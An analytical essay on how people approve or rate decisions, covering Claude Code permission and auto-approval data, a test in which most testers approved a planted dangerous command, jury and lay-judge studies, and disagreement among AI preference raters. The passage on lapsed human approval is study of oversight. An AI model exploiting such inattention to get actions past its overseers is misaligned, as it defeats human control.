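Some of the best data on everyday approval come from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software. Until August 2026, its standard setting asked the user for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Users could also turn on automatic approval and interrupt the agent if they saw something wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (the agent's work between a user's message and its next stop), compared with 5% for new users.

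Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users stop checking every step and intervene when something goes wrong, which would be a skill. Interruptions might rise even without this skill, because a user who has turned off permission requests can no longer stop an action by refusing one. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more help. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to correct the agent or give it missing technical information, but another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* plays down the rise, saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

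Self-selection could explain much of the change in automatic approval. The data cover people who joined after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study five months later. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time must have averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that much may have trusted it from the start, while more cautious users may have stopped or used it less. To separate the effect of experience from self-selection, Anthropic would have to follow the same people over time.

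Habituation is a third possibility, which Anthropic tested more directly. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on a coding task. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already seen 50 or more requests.

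This is strong evidence that people miss dangerous requests, but weaker evidence that repetition is the cause. If the testers who saw 50 requests were those who clicked through them fastest, they may have been careless from the start. Only randomizing when the dangerous command appeared would rule this out, and Anthropic does not report doing so. The testers also worked in an environment set up for the study, where a mistake couldn't damage their own projects. Anthropic published the results to support replacing manual approval with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

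Real users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users are inattentive. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for whole tasks. A plan contains choices that users may disagree with, whereas most individual commands are routine. The same person could therefore seem strict or lenient as an overseer, depending on what the software asks them to approve.

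On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans. Users who had already chosen another setting could keep it. A cautious user can still choose to approve each action, but most people may never change the default. If so, Anthropic's choice of default will affect far more approvals than differences in users' knowledge of AI or trust in it.

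## What jury research shows about traits and verdicts

Jurors have been studied for longer than any other group of ordinary people who approve or reject a judgement. A prosecutor argues that the defendant is guilty, and the jurors decide whether to agree, much as an overseer decides whether to approve an AI's recommendation. Since the 1950s, psychologists have tested whether a juror's personality and attitudes predict that decision. *Jury Decision Making* (Devine, Clayton and colleagues, 2001) found 206 studies of juries that deliberated, and there are many more of individual jurors.

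### Measuring a leaning towards conviction

Early studies measured general authoritarianism, while later ones measured legal authoritarianism, which is the same outlook applied to courts, the police and the rights of the accused. The Jury Expert's *Take Me to Your Leader* (2009) reports that authoritarian jurors convict more often, punish more severely and think the defendant is more likely to be guilty.

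The Juror Bias Scale separates that last belief from severity. Curley, Munro and Dror (2022), in *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making*, describe its 17 statements, which fall into two groups. Nine concern how likely accused people are to be guilty. One of them is that defence lawyers care about making money and not about guilt or innocence. The other eight concern how sure a juror should be before convicting, and include the statement that a 90% chance of guilt is enough in a murder case. (Blackstone, whose ratio implies 91%, would just have disagreed.)

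In the threshold model, the first group of statements measures the juror's starting estimate of p and the second measures the threshold, so two jurors can have the same total score for different reasons.

The Pretrial Juror Attitude Questionnaire has 29 statements on six subjects, including readiness to convict, confidence in the legal system, racial bias and the belief that criminality is inborn. The table compares mock-trial results for three of its parts with results for the two kinds of authoritarianism. The authoritarianism figures come from Narby, Cutler and Moran's 1993 meta-analysis of 20 studies, which Devine and colleagues summarise.

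| Trait | Correlation with verdict | Share of variance | Would convict: upper half | Would convict: lower half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General authoritarianism | 0.11 | 1% | 54% | 46% |
| Legal authoritarianism | 0.19 | 4% | 58% | 42% |
| Readiness to convict | 0.39 | 15% | 66% | 34% |
| Confidence in the legal system | 0.34 | 12% | 64% | 36% |
| Racial bias | 0.06 | under 1% | 52% | 48% |

Squaring a correlation (r) gives the share of the variation in verdicts that a trait accounts for, so a correlation of 0.2 means 4%. The last two columns show the conviction rates that each correlation implies if half of all jurors would convict and the trait follows a bell curve. Jurors in the upper half of the trait are on average 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, and each standard deviation raises the chance of convicting by 50r percentage points. The upper half therefore convicts 50 + 40r per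 cent of the time.

Four per cent corresponds to a gap of about 15 percentage points between the more and less authoritarian halves of the population, but the evidence still matters more. In the studies Devine and colleagues reviewed, strong evidence typically raised conviction rates by 24 to 70 points compared with weak evidence.

Readiness to convict predicts verdicts much better than authoritarianism does, partly because it is so similar to the verdict itself. Like a measure of punitiveness based on test cases, it may help forecast a person's decisions without explaining them. The scales also overlap. In a study by Lundrigan and colleagues, described by Curley and colleagues, the pretrial questionnaire explained 18.2% of the variance in verdicts, and adding both the Juror Bias Scale and a measure of legal authoritarianism raised this only to 21.2%. Jurors who leaned towards conviction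 also interpreted "beyond reasonable doubt" as a lower standard. This accounted for only part of the link between attitudes and verdicts, so the attitudes seem to affect verdicts in other ways too.

Jurors' demographics are a poor substitute for these scales. *Juror characteristics on trial* describes the evidence on demographics as weak and inconsistent. A newer meta-analysis by Devine and Caughlin, cited in *Greater Knowledge Enhances Complainant Credibility and Increases Jury Convictions*, found that women were slightly more likely than men to convict, particularly among students.

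Jurors' attitudes to the particular crime can matter more than their general attitudes. In *Intimate partner rape*, a 2026 study of 435 mock jurors, belief in common rape myths predicted verdicts, as did ethnicity and education, but general readiness to convict did not. *Stranger Rape or Impromptu Consensual Sex?* (2025) correctly predicted only 64% of 156 people's pre-deliberation verdicts, even though it used their personality, belief in rape myths, past victimisation and demographics.

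There is less direct evidence on punitiveness. In *What's in the Box?*, 82 Canadian mock jurors chose between a guilty verdict and a finding that mental disorder made the defendant not criminally responsible. Jurors with more punitive views were more confident in a guilty verdict, but punitiveness did not reliably predict which verdict jurors chose.

### Why attitudes matter most in close cases

In the 1950s, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked American trial judges how they would have decided about 3,500 cases that juries had heard, and published the results in 1966. Judge and jury agreed in 78% of the cases. The jury was more lenient in 19% and harsher in 3%. According to *Liberation Reconsidered*, Kalven and Zeisel attributed 54% of the disagreements to different readings of the evidence and 40% to jurors' feelings about the defendant or the law. By that estimate, feelings changed the result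 in about 9% of all trials. But these explanations came from the judges, who were guessing why juries had disagreed with them.

Kalven and Zeisel noticed that jurors' feelings and doubtful evidence often occurred together. They proposed the liberation hypothesis, which is that jurors rarely defy clear evidence, but uncertainty frees them to decide according to their sympathies.

For *The Impacts of Evidence and Extralegal Factors in Jurors' Decisions*, Reskin and Visher (1986) interviewed 331 jurors from 38 sexual assault trials in Indianapolis. The jurors recalled how sure of the defendant's guilt they had been before deliberating. Observers had recorded whether the court heard evidence that is hard to dispute, such as a recovered weapon or an injury. That evidence, together with the jurors' recollections of it, explained 23% of the variation in their judgements. The share rose to 39% when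 Reskin and Visher added the jurors' attitudes to crime and their opinions of the defendant and the woman who reported the assault. These attitudes and opinions had an effect mainly in cases with little hard evidence.

Jurors with a tough attitude to crime were only slightly more likely to believe the defendant was guilty (a correlation of 0.16). Jurors with a low opinion of the woman's moral character were less likely to believe it, and this correlation was much stronger (−0.45). Some of the low opinion may have been a result of doubting her account, because a juror who had decided she was lying would probably also think less of her.

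Experiments have found a similar pattern. Curley and colleagues describe an experiment in which jurors' scores on the Juror Bias Scale affected their verdicts when the evidence was ambiguous but not when it favoured the prosecution. Findings on death sentences are more mixed. Devine and colleagues report that racial disparities in Philadelphia were largest for crimes of moderate seriousness, whereas a Kentucky study found substantial disparities at every level of seriousness.

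Jurors' dispositions change more verdicts when the evidence is balanced, but this could happen even if jurors think the same way in every case. In the severity equation used for examiners and judges, a fixed difference in severity changes more decisions when a case is close. Reskin and Visher's scale also stopped at "certainly guilty", which left attitudes little room to show an effect in strong cases. To show that doubt makes jurors rely more on their feelings, researchers would have to find that attitudes have a larger effect on the log-odds of conviction in close cases than in strong ones.

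Curley and colleagues argue that contested trials tend to be ambiguous, because suspects facing strong evidence often confess and weak cases seldom reach court. Similarly, if a bank let software settle the obvious loan applications, its staff would be left with the ambiguous ones. They would see fewer cases, but their dispositions would influence a larger share of them.

### The limits of mock juries

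Two thirds of the studies Devine and colleagues reviewed used mock juries, often made up of students. These juries typically had half an hour to reach a verdict with no real consequences. Researchers also choose evenly balanced cases because strong evidence would hide the influences they want to study. If attitudes matter most in close cases, this makes their influence look larger than it would be across a court's whole caseload.

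The correlation of 0.16 among real jurors in Indianapolis is close to the 0.19 for legal authoritarianism in mock trials, which suggests that mock trials are not wildly misleading. But the two scales measured different attitudes, and the Indianapolis jurors answered after their trials, which may have changed their views. Devine and colleagues found no study that had tested how authoritarian jurors affect the verdicts of actual juries.

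### Swedish lay judges chosen by political parties

Swedish courts allow a much better test with real defendants. In serious criminal cases, a professual judge sits with three lay judges, and all four have equal votes. Political parties nominate the lay judges in proportion to their local election results. *Politics in the Courtroom* (Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson, 2019) relies on the fact that the Gothenburg District Court assigns lay judges to cases essentially at random. Lay judges receive their dates far in advance and learn which case they will hear only when they arrive.

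Anwar and colleagues report in an earlier draft that they collected 956 cases of violent or threatening crime from 2009 to 2012, involving 1,152 defendants. To check the assignment, they ran 40 tests of whether the make-up of a panel was related to the defendant or the alleged crime. Two tests were significant at the 5% level, the number expected by chance.

The comparison focused on parties far from the political centre. In national surveys, supporters of the far-right, anti-immigration Sweden Democrats were 24 percentage points more likely than Social Democrats to favour longer prison sentences, while supporters of the far-left, feminist Left Party were 15 points less likely. If panel members' general severity determined verdicts, panels with a Sweden Democrat should have convicted more often and panels with a Left Party member less often.

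They did not. Among defendants who had not fully admitted guilt, having a Sweden Democrat on the panel made no significant difference to the overall conviction rate. Having a Left Party member raised it slightly, if anything. Clear effects appeared only when Anwar and colleagues separated the cases by type:

| Lay judge on the panel | Type of case | Change in share of charges leading to conviction |
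|---|---|---|
| Sweden Democrat | Defendant with an Arabic name | +17 points |
| Sweden Democrat | Defendant under 21 | +16 points |
| Left Party member | Female victim | +14 points |

Panels convicted on about 82% of charges overall, so a 17-point increase would make conviction almost certain. In their conclusion, Anwar and colleagues put the effect for Arabic-named defendants at 26 points, but that figure is the difference between the effect on these defendants and the effect on everyone else.

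The 26-point difference has a margin of error of roughly 20 points either way. A Sweden Democrat sat on only 9% of panels and 22% of defendants had Arabic names, so only about 20 defendants in the main analysis would have had both an Arabic name and a Sweden Democrat on their panel. The finding is more credible than the small sample alone would imply, because Anwar and colleagues tested few types of case and chose Arabic names and female victims to match the parties' main policies. They also cite a study by Linna Marten, which found that Swedish courts were more likely to reject asylum appeals when a Sweden Democrat was on the panel.

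The results cannot show which lay judges were right, because nobody knows which defendants were guilty. Left Party members may have corrected a tendency to disbelieve women, or they may have convicted on weak evidence. Either way, the same evidence led to different verdicts depending on who happened to be sitting that day. The differences were mostly in which cases ended in conviction, not in the overall conviction rate.

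One member of a four-person panel can't convict anyone alone, so part of the effect must have come through the other members. When the victim was female, the share of charges on which other lay judges voted to convict was 13 percentage points higher if they sat with a Left Party colleague. Some of them may have changed their votes only to avoid recording a disagreement, which fewer than 2% of lay judges did over a verdict. Anwar and colleagues estimate that at least 15 to 30% of the main effects on colleagues did not come from this wish for unanimity.

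### Advice from a judge and advice from an AI

Unlike the Swedish lay judges, participants in two experiments in Japan had an AI to advise them. *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* (Watamura, Liu and Ioku, 2025) reports the experiments, which had 1,735 and 1,731 participants. In Japan, citizens help to decide sentences as well as guilt. Participants read about a killing, along with the opinions of an experienced judge and an AI trained on case law, and chose a sentence on a scale from 1 (a suspended sentence) to 8 (prison). For half the participants, the judge recommended prison and the AI recommended a suspended sentence. For the other half, the recommendations were reversed.

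Some participants read about a sympathetic defendant, such as a woman who had killed her violent husband. Others read about someone with less excuse, such as a woman fed up with her chronically ill husband. Watamura and colleagues expected people to side with the judge in the sympathetic cases, which seem to need human understanding, but found no sign of this. The defendant's circumstances moved the average answer by 1.8 points in the first experiment and 2.3 in the second. Based on the published statistics, swapping the two recommendations moved it by about 0.05 and 0.2 points, and neither change was statistically significant.

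It is tempting to conclude that people trusted the AI as much as the judge, but they may have ignored both. Suppose a participant gives the judge's opinion a weight of w₁ and the AI's a weight of w₂. Swapping the opinions changes the answer by

(w₁ − w₂) × (the distance between the two recommendations).

The difference between the weights given to the judge and the AI is zero when both are 0.4 and when both are 0, so it doesn't show how much influence they had. A group that received no advice, or one in which the judge and AI agreed, would have shown this. The averages could also hide some people who strongly favoured the AI and others who strongly favoured the judge. Watamura and colleagues did not measure attitudes to AI, so the experiments can't show whether those attitudes mattered.

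The researchers removed everyone who got any of three simple questions about the case wrong, leaving 787 and 860 participants. The results therefore describe fairly attentive readers, and an overseer with a long queue may be more like the excluded participants.

### From jurors to overseers of AI

Jurors hear two sides, each trying to expose the weaknesses of the other's case. Many overseers see one recommendation and a file, and the Utah bail judges had no hearing. With less to distinguish one case from another, more cases are close, so disposition can affect more decisions. The AI's recommendation reduces this effect to the extent that the overseer gives it weight. The order of the information may also matter. Curley and colleagues cite experiments in which mock jurors began to favour one side before hearing all the evidence, then interpreted later evidence to fit. An overseer who sees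 the recommendation before the file may similarly lean towards the AI's answer from the start.

Deliberation seems to reduce the influence of jurors' attitudes on their verdicts. The pretrial questionnaire explained 21% of the variance in verdicts before discussion and 15% afterwards, while the Juror Bias Scale explained about 12% before and 6% after. Anwar and colleagues cite surveys by Hans and Waters in which more than half of unanimous American juries included someone who would have voted differently alone. The pre-deliberation figures are therefore more relevant to an overseer who works alone.

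An overseer may also decide hundreds of cases, whereas most jurors decide one, so even a juror's strong disposition affects few defendants. If the 15-point gap between more and less authoritarian jurors carried over to 500 close cases, two overseers from opposite halves of the scale would differ by about 75 approvals on average.

Experience does not seem to remove such differences. Swedish lay judges typically work 10 to 15 days a year over a four-year term, and their party still mattered. Devine and colleagues found that people with prior jury service were, if anything, slightly more inclined to convict. These jurors also seemed to compare each case with earlier ones. In 40 close trials, juries convicted less often when they included people who had previously seen a particularly strong prosecution case. An overseer's threshold for approving a recommendation may therefore depend on which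 recommendations came earlier as well as on disposition.

Jurors and AI overseers decide different things, which is probably the main limit on comparing them. Jurors decide whether someone committed a crime, and their views on crime obviously affect that judgment. Such views have much less to do with whether a borrower will repay a loan or where a tumour ends. Even among jurors, general readiness to convict did not predict verdicts in the partner-rape study, while beliefs about rape did. To predict overseers' decisions, an employer would probably need a questionnaire about the kind of case they handle, and would have to test it again when their work changed.

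## How much raters differ, and how much of it is disposition

Raters' attitudes can predict their ratings. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans how offensive and how racist they found 15 social media posts. Five posts were hostile to Black people, five were harmless posts in African American English, and five contained casual swearing. Participants also answered questions about their politics and their views on race, free speech and hate speech. The higher people scored on a scale of racist beliefs, the less racist they thought the anti-Black posts were (a correlation of −0.57). Conservatives also saw less racism in these posts than liberals did (−0.44).

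As with the authoritarianism scales, the first correlation is probably due partly to overlap between the scale and the posts, because the scale measures how far people deny racial inequality and one of the posts made light of anti-Black racism. Conservatives gave higher toxicity ratings than liberals to the posts in African American English and to those with swearing, so the two groups differed in which posts they rated as more toxic, not only in how lenient they were.

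A second study was closer to ordinary rating work, with 173 raters and 571 posts, each rated by six people. Raters with racist beliefs again saw less racism in the anti-Black posts, but conservatism no longer clearly predicted the ratings. The study had about a quarter as many raters as the first, so it had less chance of detecting a link.

Most rating projects use three to five people per item. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 104 Americans judge the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. The majority disagreed with in-house safety experts about 34% of the conversations. In 30%, the expert thought the conversation unsafe and the majority thought it safe. The reverse happened in 4%.

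The experts seem to have had a stricter threshold, since random mistakes would not be so lopsided. But they also write the guidelines for raters, so they may have been applying company policy rather than their own severity. The dataset doesn't show which explanation is right, because it records raters' race, gender and age but not their attitudes. Aroyo and colleagues also excluded 19 other raters for poor work, which could mean rushing or giving every conversation the same label. That rule could also remove someone who sincerely found every conversation acceptable.

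*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) includes more information about its raters. The 1,500 participants answered questions about their background, their familiarity with language models and how they wanted a model to behave. They then rated models' answers without any guidelines on what made an answer good. Each rating is linked to the rater's profile, so other researchers can look for the sources of disagreement.

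### Traits and judgements of harm

In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 Americans rate how harmful the same 150 prompts were, from 0 (asking about today's weather) to 100 (asking for help trafficking children). They chose mostly borderline prompts from a set that a language model had written at graded levels of harm. They also collected ten facts about each rater's background and 21 psychological measures, including values, moral concerns and empathy, and condensed the measures into three broad factors.

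Raters tended to give higher scores if they had more experience of online abuse or used social media more, and lower scores if they were male, liberal or more educated. But these traits accounted for only 2.3% of the variation in scores, compared with 27.3% for features of the prompts, such as whether they involved crime or harm to children. The traits' share rose to 6.9% when Li and colleagues also allowed for combinations of traits, such as being conservative and having experienced online abuse.

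Li and colleagues point out that most of the variation was between prompts, which limits what raters' traits can explain. On its own, a trait can explain only why some people give higher scores than others on average. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues later reanalysed the same data in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026). Their statistics imply that raters' average scores had a standard deviation of about 13 points, so two raters picked at random would differ by about 15 points on average, even though they had scored the same prompts.

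That is a large difference in severity, unless it only reflects how people use a 100-point scale. It would change which prompts a rater labels as harmful, but it might not change which of two answers the rater prefers, because adding 15 points to both scores leaves the same answer ahead.

Suppose individual scores have a standard deviation of 33 points. Differences between raters' averages would then make up about 16% of all the variation (13² ÷ 33²), and the 2.3% explained by the traits would be about 15% of those differences. But Li and colleagues' analysis used 13 traits and only 100 people, and 13 random numbers per person would have explained about 13% of the differences by chance. The measured traits may therefore explain very little about which raters are severe.

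Li and colleagues report that ten of the 13 traits were statistically significant. But their model allowed for lasting differences between prompts and not between raters, so it treated one person's 150 scores almost as if they came from 150 people. The 6.9% figure is even less reliable, because the researchers selected 24 traits and combinations of traits from about 90 candidates to fit the same 100 raters.

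By comparison, Sap and colleagues' scale of racist beliefs accounted for about a third of the differences between raters' average scores for the anti-Black posts. The scale and the posts were about the same subject, whereas Li and colleagues used general traits to predict judgements on topics from privacy to self-harm.

Raters do seem to have lasting tendencies, even if these traits don't reveal them. Li and colleagues gave a language model 100 of one person's scores and asked it to predict that person's other 50. Its predictions were off by an average of 19.6 points, compared with 25.4 when its examples were the group's average scores. If people scored all the prompts in one sitting, some of this improvement could come from their mood that day.

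### Raters who contradict themselves

Some disagreement between raters may be passing variation rather than disposition, but few preference datasets include the repeated judgements needed to tell them apart. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for near-repeats in PRISM and PluriHarms, using software that estimates how similar two texts are in meaning. They called a pair of ratings inconsistent if the same person's scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale.

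In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent. In 44 of these, the prompt, the answer and the model were the same both times. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange, in which the user wrote "Hello" and the chatbot offered to help.

Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 cases by probable cause. They attributed 25 to "non-attitudes", meaning answers from people with no real opinion on the question, and 14 to preferences formed on the spot. For example, one person gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. That person may have found the neutrality balanced one time and evasive the other.

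These explanations are the researchers' interpretations. The researchers report that every inconsistency over generic content, such as greetings, was a non-attitude, but they had used content type to help classify the cases. Careless clicks could also explain some of the inconsistencies, though Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks.

In PluriHarms, 240 of 673 pairs of ratings (35.7%) were inconsistent, but this figure overstates how often raters contradicted themselves. All 673 came from seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those pairs the researchers judged one prompt to be more harmful than the other. A rater who scored such prompts 20 points apart may have been right.

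In the other three pairs, the two requests had the same meaning but different wording. Their scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 points in 17%. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. In a small follow-up survey that changed the wording only slightly, about 13% of raters were inconsistent.

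When people rated the same or equivalent material again, their answers were usually within about 15 points of their first. A single rating is an unreliable measure of a person's view, but random error does not explain all the disagreement between raters.

### Whether consistent raters are stricter

The more consistent half of PluriHarms raters gave prompts harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Ghafouri and colleagues argue from this gap that the inconsistency is not random noise, which would tend to cancel out over many ratings. If they are right, giving all raters equal weight makes harm labels more lenient than the more consistent raters would choose.

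But they measured consistency differently for this comparison. They grouped prompts by theme, such as privacy or harm to children, and calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of a person's scores within a theme ÷ expected variance of random groups of that person's scores.

A ratio well below 1 counts as consistent, but prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in seriousness. Suppose five prompts about self-harm range from an academic question to a request for dangerous instructions. A rater who gives all five a score of 80 looks perfectly consistent, while one who gives them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 looks inconsistent but may be drawing careful distinctions. Some of the 13-point gap may therefore reflect whether raters react to the topic or to the particular request.

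Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out highly inconsistent raters changes the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. In their appendix, they simulated panels of five raters, using a score of 50 to separate harmful from harmless. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels from the more consistent half gave a different label for 17 of the 150 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half did so for 11. The 18.6% appears to be the sum of these two results, in which case removing the less consistent half would change about 11% of labels. Removing a random half would also change some labels, especially because most of the prompts were borderline.

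None of 14 measured traits, including age, education, politics and the three psychological factors, significantly predicted a rater's inconsistency ratio. Lasting differences between raters accounted for only about 11% of the variation in the ratio, while the theme accounted for about half. The same person could therefore appear consistent on one theme and inconsistent on another. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is not a stable individual trait, but they would need to retest the same people on another day to establish that.

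### Group averages and individual raters

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap between what demographics reveal and what a person's own ratings reveal. They combined five datasets, including DICES. Across the five, 2,614 people had rated texts for qualities such as offensiveness, politeness and safety. They trained a language model to predict how a given person would rate a given text.

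The model's predictions improved when it also received the rater's age, gender, race and education. They improved much more when it instead received the rater's identification number, which let it learn the rater's habits from their other ratings. Adding the demographics to the number made little difference.

For people whose ratings the model had never seen, demographics gave no improvement over the text alone. Identification numbers couldn't help either, because the model had no earlier ratings to connect them with. Among raters the model had seen, most of the improvement from demographics came from people whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique, so it identified them just as a number would. Orlikowski and colleagues did not test attitudes, so an attitude measure like Sap and colleagues' might still help with new raters.

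Groups can differ on average even when membership is a poor predictor of any one member's view. Assuming that an individual shares the group's average view is called the ecological fallacy. In Sap and colleagues' first study, Black raters gave the anti-Black posts an average offensiveness score of 3.85 out of 5 and white raters gave them 3.59, a gap of about 0.3 standard deviations. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Black rater would give a higher score than a randomly chosen white rater only about 58% of the time.

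The difference in averages can still matter to a developer, because averaging over many raters removes individual quirks but not differences between groups. By Sap and colleagues' figures, replacing a large pool of white raters with a large pool of Black raters would raise the average score for these posts by about a quarter of a point. A developer could predict that change fairly well, but not how any particular new rater would score a post.

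Members of a group may not agree with each other much either. In *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024) studied judgements of whether 2,338 comments on American cable news videos were offensive. On their measure of agreement, 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Republicans scored 0.139 with one another and 0.154 with everyone else. Democrats agreed slightly more with one another (0.176) than with everyone else (0.148). With so little agreement within each party, one Republican and one Democrat could hardly represent the views of both parties.

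Republicans agreed with one another more when they guessed what Democrats would find offensive (0.164) than when they gave their own opinions. Perhaps they shared a stereotype of Democrats. If so, developers who ask raters to speak for another group might get answers that look more reliable than people's own views but are no more accurate.

Disagreement is also common in personal advice. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) collected ten people's choices in each of 2,262 everyday dilemmas, which were based on questionnaires about empathy, assertiveness, impulsiveness and control of emotions. Nearly everyone agreed on some dilemmas, but people split evenly on others. An even split may reflect different dispositions, or it may mean that most people found the choice difficult and could have chosen either action. Ten choices are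 also too few to compare groups within a single dilemma. If three of five women and two of five men chose the same action, the difference could easily be chance.

### Strain and mood

The effects of fatigue and mood may not cancel out over time if the job keeps many raters under the same strain for months. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that distressed raters may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional approval. This preference would look like a disposition in the data, even though working conditions caused it.

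If raters make a share f of their ratings under strain, and strain raises their chance of preferring the comforting answer by δ, the overall preference for that answer rises by f × δ. In one of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's examples, strain affects 20% of ratings and raises that chance by 15 percentage points, so a comforting answer that would have won 50% of comparisons wins 53%. Collecting more ratings under the same conditions doesn't remove the shift, because strain affects the new ratings too.

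Raters who share working conditions also provide less evidence than the same number of independent raters. If a company has 1,000 raters in groups of 200, and the correlation between ratings within a group is 0.1, it has the equivalent of only about 48 independent raters. Checks for disagreement between colleagues could miss a tendency that the whole group shares.

All of this is a hypothesis, and the numbers are illustrative. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderators, who repeatedly see violent and abusive material. There is much less evidence about people who compare chatbots' answers. Some of those comparisons involve abuse or suicide, and the same contractors may assign workers to both kinds of task, but nobody has published records showing how often they do.

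Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit based on five predictions. The most direct is that as raters are exposed to more distressing material, they should increasingly prefer answers that validate the user. Only companies with records of individual raters can test this prediction. If raters' preferences stayed stable after allowing for changes in topic, model and instructions, this result would count against the hypothesis.

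Outsiders can test whether a model is especially comforting when users mention distress but not when they ask neutral questions. Finding this pattern would be weak evidence about the raters, because the developer may have chosen that style deliberately. If strain on the raters is the cause, replacing them would help only until the new raters came under the same strain.

### How people behave when they know they are training an AI

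Raters may also judge differently because they know how their judgements will be used. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, studied this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither player gets anything, so turning down an unfair offer costs the second player money.

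WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* describes five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants playing for $1 to $6. Participants who were told that their choices would train an AI to make proposals rejected more unfair offers than those who weren't told this, whether or not they could benefit from the AI's training. People might be less willing to reject unfair offers if it cost them a week's pay.

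Participants who had trained an AI continued to reject unfair offers more often when they played again, even though they knew their choices would no longer train one. Treiman and colleagues interpret this as a new habit. A disposition measured after someone has worked as a rater may therefore be partly a result of that work.

The participants may have wanted to teach the AI to be fair, but the researchers did not ask about their motives. According to WashU, Kool thinks the experiment may simply have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers, without much thought about the future. *Do people think fast or slow when training AI* (2025) supports this view. It interprets rejections by people training an AI as a sign of intuition, because accepting unfair offers would have maximised their current and future rewards. But the rejections alone can't rule out a deliberate choice, because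 a person who cares more about fairness than money would also reject the offers after careful thought.

These experiments compared groups who had different information, so they show an effect of the role rather than personality. People with the same disposition could give different answers depending on whether they thought they were training an AI. A company that tested applicants' sense of fairness in an ordinary game might therefore underestimate how strict they would be as raters.

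## How ratings from different people become one trained model

A developer who has collected thousands of choices between pairs of outputs needs to turn them into one score for each output. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each output a score, r, and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A)).

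Equal scores give a 50% chance of choosing A, a lead of 1 for A gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The log-odds of choosing A are r_A − r_B. This is similar to the equation that examiners use to measure severity, with a rival output in place of the judge. The developer looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. In practice, a neural network called the reward model calculates r from the text of each output.

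### What one score leaves out

The equation has no term for the rater. Suppose 70% of choices favour A over B. Every rater could be picking A seven times in ten, or 70% of raters could always pick A while the rest always pick B. A's fitted lead over B is 0.85 in both cases.

*Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Lipton and Leqi, 2024) proves that when raters repeatedly compare the same two outputs, the fitted scores reproduce the share of all raters' choices that each output received. The paper calls this majority voting, but the scores still record a 70% preference as 70%. The majority gains its full advantage later, when the developer trains a language model to produce outputs that score highly.

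They also prove that the pooled figure describes a minority group less accurately than the majority, and that the gap widens as the majority grows. Suppose 80% of raters choose the shorter answer 90% of the time, and the other 20% choose it 10% of the time. The pooled figure is 74%, which is 16 points too low for the majority and 64 points too high for the minority. If the majority makes up 95% of raters, the pooled figure is 86%, and the errors are 4 and 76 points.

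Pooling also hides how strongly people feel. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Its developer asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of users are well off and find the information a small nuisance, with a value of −1, while the other 20% value it at +10. The average value is +1.2, but 80% of the choices are against showing it.

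If raters scored each output instead of choosing between two, a simple average of their scores would recover the +1.2. This works only if all raters use the scale in the same way, and the 15-point differences between PluriHarms raters are a reason to doubt that they do.

More data of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even with unlimited anonymous choices, no method can always rank outputs by their average value. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends the proof to raters whose choices vary at random, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes.

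Asking each person the same question several times helps show how strong their preferences are, because people with strong preferences answer more consistently. But *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) shows that for any fixed number of repeats, two populations can produce identical data even though their average preferences point in opposite directions. Adding more repeats only reduces how large a difference in average preferences can go undetected.

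### Why the compromise can beat the majority's favourite

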